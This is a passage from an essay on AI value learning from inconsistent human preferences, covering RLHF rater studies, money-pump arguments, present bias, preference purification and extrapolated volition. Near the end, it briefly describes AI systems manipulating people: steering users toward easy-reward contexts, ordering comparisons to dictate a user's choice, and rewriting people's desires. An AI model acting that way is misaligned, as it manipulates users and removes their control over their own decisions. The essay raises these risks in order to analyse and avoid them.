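Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit them. Chan and colleagues suggested training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, because this could reveal more about their goals. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested a similar idea with people who compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

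A learning system might assume that people prefer the clip with the higher score, or the clip with the better decisions. These can differ. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its goal may score more during the clip than one heading straight for the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people's answers towards one assumption or the other:

| Method | People in each group | Did answers fit the intended model better? |
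|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score, or how far its decisions fell short of the best | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both models |
| Train people to judge clips by one of these measures | 10 | Yes, for both models |
| Ask about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making" | 9 | Significantly only for the score |

The system usually learned better rewards when people's answers fitted the intended model more closely. But people trained to judge by score followed the score-based model more closely than untrained people did, and the system still learned worse rewards from their answers. When other participants received the same training and then judged a different game, only those trained to judge by score fitted their model significantly better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that judging the quality of decisions had tired the others. In a version of the game with random events, a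 question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted answers towards another.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aimed to change how people express preferences without changing the underlying rewards. That distinction is easy to maintain in this experiment because the researchers set the rewards themselves and taught everyone the points system first. Changing the question or the training could affect how participants reported those rewards, but not the rewards themselves. The experiment can't show whether the same methods would leave people's own values unchanged.

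When asked about their own values, people may construct a preference on the spot, and training them in how to judge could shape what they construct. Someone taught to judge a chatbot's advice only by its immediate results might stop noticing that it is condescending. Their answers would then fit the model very well while leaving out something they care about, so we can't tell from a good fit alone whether the measurement succeeded.

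Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to be trained in different models for judging outcomes that affect their own lives. If the training changes only how people express their values, the reward functions learned from each group should broadly agree and predict equally well what people later choose without being told how to judge.

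## Whether inconsistent preferences should be corrected

Training people to answer consistently is an improvement only if their inconsistency was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't determine this from behaviour alone, so we need some other basis for calling it a mistake. One popular basis is that inconsistency can leave people worse off in their own judgment.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a new professor, whom we can call Nora, with a choice of three contracts in 1955:

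| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Nora prefers job A to job B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only $500 a year less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Suppose one of her preferences also reverses over time. Early each month, she would rather save $20 of her next pay for retirement than spend it, but on payday she would rather spend it.

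### Paying to go round in a circle

Nora starts with contract A, and a corrupt dean offers her a series of trades for $20 each:

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process. Philosophers call this a money pump. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes used one in 1955 to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

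If Nora knows about the trades in advance, she can avoid the trap by working backwards from the last one. She would accept trade 3, so accepting trade 2 would leave her with A again and $60 less. She would rather keep C, so she refuses trade 2. She still accepts trade 1, because she prefers getting C for $20 to keeping A, and she pays only once.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) shows that a persistent dean can still exploit Nora. The dean now repeats any offer that Nora refuses, up to three offers in total. If she refuses to swap C for B, she will accept when the dean asks again, and end up with B. If she refuses the first trade, she will also end up with B. She would rather pay another $20 and have A, so she accepts all three trades.

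This argument assumes that Nora would trust herself to choose rationally even after a choice that she considers irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that doesn't need this assumption. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
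3. Swap A for C at no charge.

Nora would accept offer 3, because she prefers C to A. Refusing offer 2 would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept it to get B, which she prefers. That means refusing offer 1 would leave her with B, and she would rather pay $20 for A. She pays for a contract she could have kept by refusing every offer. If an extra cent never changes her preference between two contracts, a longer version of the scheme can cost her over $1 million.

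Nora could also decide to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson objects that when offer 3 comes, she prefers C all things considered, so refusing it means acting against her own preference. If she changes her preferences to make refusing easier, she avoids the problem only by giving up her cyclic preferences. This objection assumes that a choice should depend only on what is still possible, which defenders of resolute planning reject.

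Few people ever meet such a dean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument that competition between traders would drive money pumpers out of the market. Gustafsson thinks how rare money pumpers are is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. But it matters to an AI system trying to make Nora's life go better.

The more serious limitation is that a money pump doesn't reveal which preference is wrong. Reversing any one of the three removes the cycle, and each reversal gives Nora a different favourite:

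| Preference reversed | New ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Even if the argument succeeds, an AI system that corrects the cycle has to pick Nora's job on some other basis.

### Cycles that seem reasonable

In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a person, the "self-torturer", who might have good reasons for cyclic preferences. The self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week, after trying out the settings, the person can stay at the current one or receive $10,000 to move up by one. They can never permanently move down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step seems worth taking. But at setting 1,000, the pain is so bad that the person would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

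Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same. Suppose the person repeatedly writes down how each setting feels. If every setting produced the same mix of answers as the one before, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. The mix must therefore change somewhere, even if the person can't notice the change by comparing two settings. For example, they might report slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. They can then ask whether that extra percentage point is worth $10,000.

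The puzzle returns if each step hurts slightly more but the money still seems worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that people who take every step are ignoring small differences in pain, much as Tversky's students ignored small differences in the chance of winning, and would revise their preferences once they saw the result. Arithmetic supports this view. If the pain at setting 1,000 is worse than losing $10 million, the average step must do more than $10,000 worth of harm, so some steps aren't worth taking. But this assumes that each step's harm has a price and that the prices add up, which someone who defends the cycle can reject.

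Other philosophers accept the cycle and ask how someone with such preferences should choose. Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes two alternatives. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman deny that anyone needs an exact stopping point. They compare avoiding agony to writing a book, where no single hour of work is essential but the writer has to work often enough. Chrisoula Andreou suggests that people can judge some outcomes in a cycle acceptable and others unacceptable. If Nora would be content with any of the three contracts, her cycle may need no correction.

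Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin go further and argue that even "better than" may not be transitive. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out their claims about pain:

- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- Unpleasant experiences range from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

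Suppose a year of torture is repeatedly made a little milder and twice as long. Each step seems to make things worse. After 99 steps, the result might be a mild discomfort lasting about 6 × 10²⁹ years, which still seems better than a year of torture. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out that these judgments don't strictly produce a cycle, because the steps in intensity might keep shrinking and never reach mild discomfort. Requiring that a finite number of steps reach it solves this problem.

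In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) contrasts two views of what makes an outcome good. On the first view, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, so each outcome can be scored separately. On the second, the factors that matter can depend on which outcomes are being compared. For example, duration might determine which of two pains is worse when they are similar in intensity, while intensity might determine it when they differ greatly. The functions v(x, y) in the theories of cyclic choice work the same way.

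Voorhoeve argues in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"* that ignoring small differences also explains these intuitions. This explanation weakens the intuitions as evidence but doesn't refute them, since true beliefs can have psychological explanations. In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), Shelly Kagan agrees that the beliefs conflict but would mostly keep transitivity, though an example involving infinity troubles him. Oscar Horta points out in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* that there are several ways to pick the best option in the whole spectrum, whether or not "better than" is transitive.

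It would help to know how Nora reacts when someone shows her the cycle. She may realise that she was treating $500 as nothing and change her mind. If she understands the conflict and still holds all three preferences, the case for correcting them is weaker.

### Whether the planner or the spender decides

People whose preferences reverse over time can also waste money. Early in the month, Nora might pay $1 to lock away her $20, then pay another $1 on payday to unlock it. She would stop wasting money if she always saved or always spent, so the waste doesn't show which of her preferences is the mistake.

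Economists often side with the planner, judging the welfare of quasi-hyperbolic discounters by setting the present-bias parameter β to 1. Some philosophers also give plans authority. Michael Bratman argues that a rational planner generally avoids changing a plan in ways they will later regret, and Nora may well regret it if she spends her savings every payday. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that people should follow whichever way of deliberating serves them best overall, even when it leads to a particular action that doesn't.

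In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. By the afternoon, they either have the money or don't, so drinking the toxin achieves nothing. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that someone who formed the intention should still drink it, which many people find absurd.

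Regret is also an unreliable guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Massimo, who can have a long massage early or a shorter one later. If he cares more about future pleasures than past ones, he may regret choosing the long massage once it is over, because the shorter one would still be ahead of him. But this regret is hardly a reason to choose the shorter massage, which would give him less pleasure.

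The spender has a case too, because Nora on payday is the one who has to go without, and she may have learned something since making the plan, such as that her boiler is broken. The planner can also be biased, for example by underestimating a sacrifice because it is far off.

There may be more than one planner. Offered $100 on one day or $103 the next, the hyperbolic discounter from earlier, with k = 0.2 per day, prefers the $103 when the first date is 30 days away but the $100 when it is 20 days away. These two plans conflict even though neither choice involves immediate temptation.

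A value learner therefore needs further evidence to decide whether to trust Nora's plan or her later choice. If she learned something new before she switched, that is a reason to trust the later choice. If she makes the same switch every payday and complains about it afterwards, that is a reason to trust the plan. If she pays to commit herself to the plan, that shows how strongly she feels when planning, but not that the plan is right. The learner may not need to choose between the two every month. As with Tenenbaum and Raffman's writer, Nora can spend the money on some paydays and still save enough for retirement.

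### Removing the bias

A value learner can correct inconsistencies by modeling a person's biases and estimating what they would choose without them. On payday, this could mean estimating what Nora would do without her present bias, which is to save. The contracts are harder to correct because no utility function fits a cycle, so the learner has to decide which comparison was mistaken.

Two different mistakes could explain Nora's choices. If she neglected $500 differences, the corrected ranking may put C first, but if she exaggerated the $1,000 difference, it should put A first.

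In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach, which they called preference purification. They argued that it treats people as if each had an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are distorted by psychological errors. A cafeteria customer might choose cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues argued that even someone with perfect information, attention and self-control might want whichever food is at the front, so better reasoning wouldn't necessarily produce a preference that is independent of the display.

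The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can use purification to estimate what would serve a person's interests, without assuming an inner rational agent or claiming that the purified preferences exist in the person's head. This reply works well when there is independent evidence of a mistake, as when a customer wrongly believes that a television has 8K resolution. It doesn't help with Nora's contracts, where the only evidence of a mistake is the inconsistency.

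The objection applies more strongly to Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal to extract a "hidden" utility function, because it suggests that something like an inner rational agent may exist in the brain. The proposal also wouldn't help with the contracts if Nora's careful deliberation itself works feature by feature.

### What the person would want on reflection

Ideal-preference theories define what is good for someone by what they would want under better conditions, for example if they knew more and had thought carefully. Muehlhauser and Helm favour this approach for advanced AI. They start from people's desires about their own desires, as when Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. They hope extrapolating people's values would remove contradictions and leave room for moral progress. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which would have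 an AI system act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that nobody knows which procedure to use, whether it would lead to a single answer, or how much small errors would matter. Nora's conclusions might depend on which arguments she hears first. If she starts with Voorhoeve and Binmore, she may decide that small sums add up and revise her ranking, but if she starts with Temkin, she may conclude that her cycle is reasonable. On payday, the real Nora may also not recognize herself in an ideal Nora who wants to save every month.

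Stuart Armstrong's proposals stay closer to what people already endorse. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests treating the preferences revealed by someone's choices as their true preferences plus a bias term. A factor counts as a bias only if the person would endorse calling it one. For example, the system would treat Nora's payday spending as a bias if she wishes she weren't tempted, but not if she is happy to be spontaneous.

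Such wishes can also need correcting. Many people would agree that removing an option they didn't choose shouldn't change their choice. But someone at dinner may politely take the second-largest piece of cake, and would take a different piece if the largest were gone. Most people would endorse the politeness over the rule, so the system also has to learn preferences about these higher-level preferences. In this simple version, higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones, though the post notes that a wish to stop procrastinating might need limits if it stifled imagination.

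In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed building a utility function from partial preferences, the small comparisons people make within their own mental models. A system would weight and combine these, guided by the person's preferences about their preferences. Nora's partial preferences might be "more prestige is better" and "more pay is better". Any fixed weights would produce a ranking of the contracts, but a wish to be consistent doesn't determine which weights to use.

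### Keeping only the choices that never conflict

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without guessing at a person's true preferences. Under their criterion, A ranks above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the wording, timing or other options. These rankings cannot form a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, a person who had to choose one of the three could not choose any of them.

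What remains of her preferences depends on that three-way choice:

| Nora's choice from all three | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|
| Always A | A over B, B over C |
| Always B | B over C, C over A |
| Always C | C over A, A over B |
| Sometimes each | None |

If she always chooses the same contract from the full set, it is the only one that no other outranks. An AI system can then recommend it without deciding which of her pairwise choices was mistaken. If her choice changes with the display, the criterion does not single out a contract. It also does not determine whether she should save or spend on payday, because she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

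Bernheim and Rangel allow observers to discard a choice if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. This can restore some rankings, but the observer then needs a standard for what counts as misunderstanding. Their criterion is cautious, and it tends to support fewer recommendations as the observer considers more circumstances.

### Doing without a single ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems shouldn't try to fit everything a person wants into one utility function. They call the usual approach preferentism, because it treats satisfying preferences as the goal of alignment. They also deny that rationality requires complete preferences. Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for completeness, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one they already turned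 down.

This reply doesn't justify cyclic preferences, because Gustafsson's argument against them doesn't assume completeness. A partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves the others open, doesn't represent Nora's cycle either. If it scores prestige and pay separately, then in any pair of contracts one has more prestige and the other pays more, so it ranks none of them, although Nora has a preference about every pair. The system would have to show her the trade-off and let her decide.

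Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against simply giving a system a different reward function for each context. A system that adds up its rewards across contexts can gain by steering people into contexts where rewards are easy to earn, for example by persuading a user to ask for easier tasks. They would instead limit how far a system's preferences extend beyond its current task, and align it with norms that suit its role and that the people affected should agree on. A good financial assistant might help Nora set up a savings plan when she asks, warn her if a series of trades leads back to where she started, and otherwise leave the decision to her.

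Someone still has to choose the norms. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes a concern raised in research that norms based on superficial values can result from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. Li also cautions that asking communities to define their own norms puts the burden on them and may work best for those that already have the means to deliberate.

### Who does the correcting

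An AI system that leaves Nora's cycle alone can still exploit it without lying to her. Suppose it asks her to compare two contracts, then compares the winner with the third:

| First comparison | Winner | Contract held back | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | C | C |
| B or C | B | A | A |
| A or C | C | B | B |

Nora always chooses the contract that the system holds back until last, so the system can get her to choose any of the three by changing the order. Showing her all three at once would remove this power, though the layout might still influence her.

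Correcting the cycle also gives the system power, because it decides which preference to reverse. This is more dangerous if the system benefits from making people easier to satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a very powerful AI system told to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewrite incoherent desires than to build a world that fits them. Asking for permission isn't a complete safeguard. *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes that a system can influence what people endorse by choosing its questions. The post suggests learning only from behaviour the system couldn't have affected, such as the person's choices over the previous year. This protects against manipulation but may preserve preferences the person has since outgrown.

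Paternalism is a risk even if the system has nothing to gain from the result. Taking the decision away from Nora may be wrong even if she would be better off saving. The case for intervening is stronger if there is evidence of a mistake beyond the inconsistency, such as a false belief or her own repeated complaints, and if she can easily undo the intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a workplace scheme that automatically puts part of each pay packet into a retirement fund and requires a month's notice to leave. Nora could join when she isn't tempted to spend the money. The notice period would stop her from leaving on a payday impulse, but she could still leave after a lasting change of mind.
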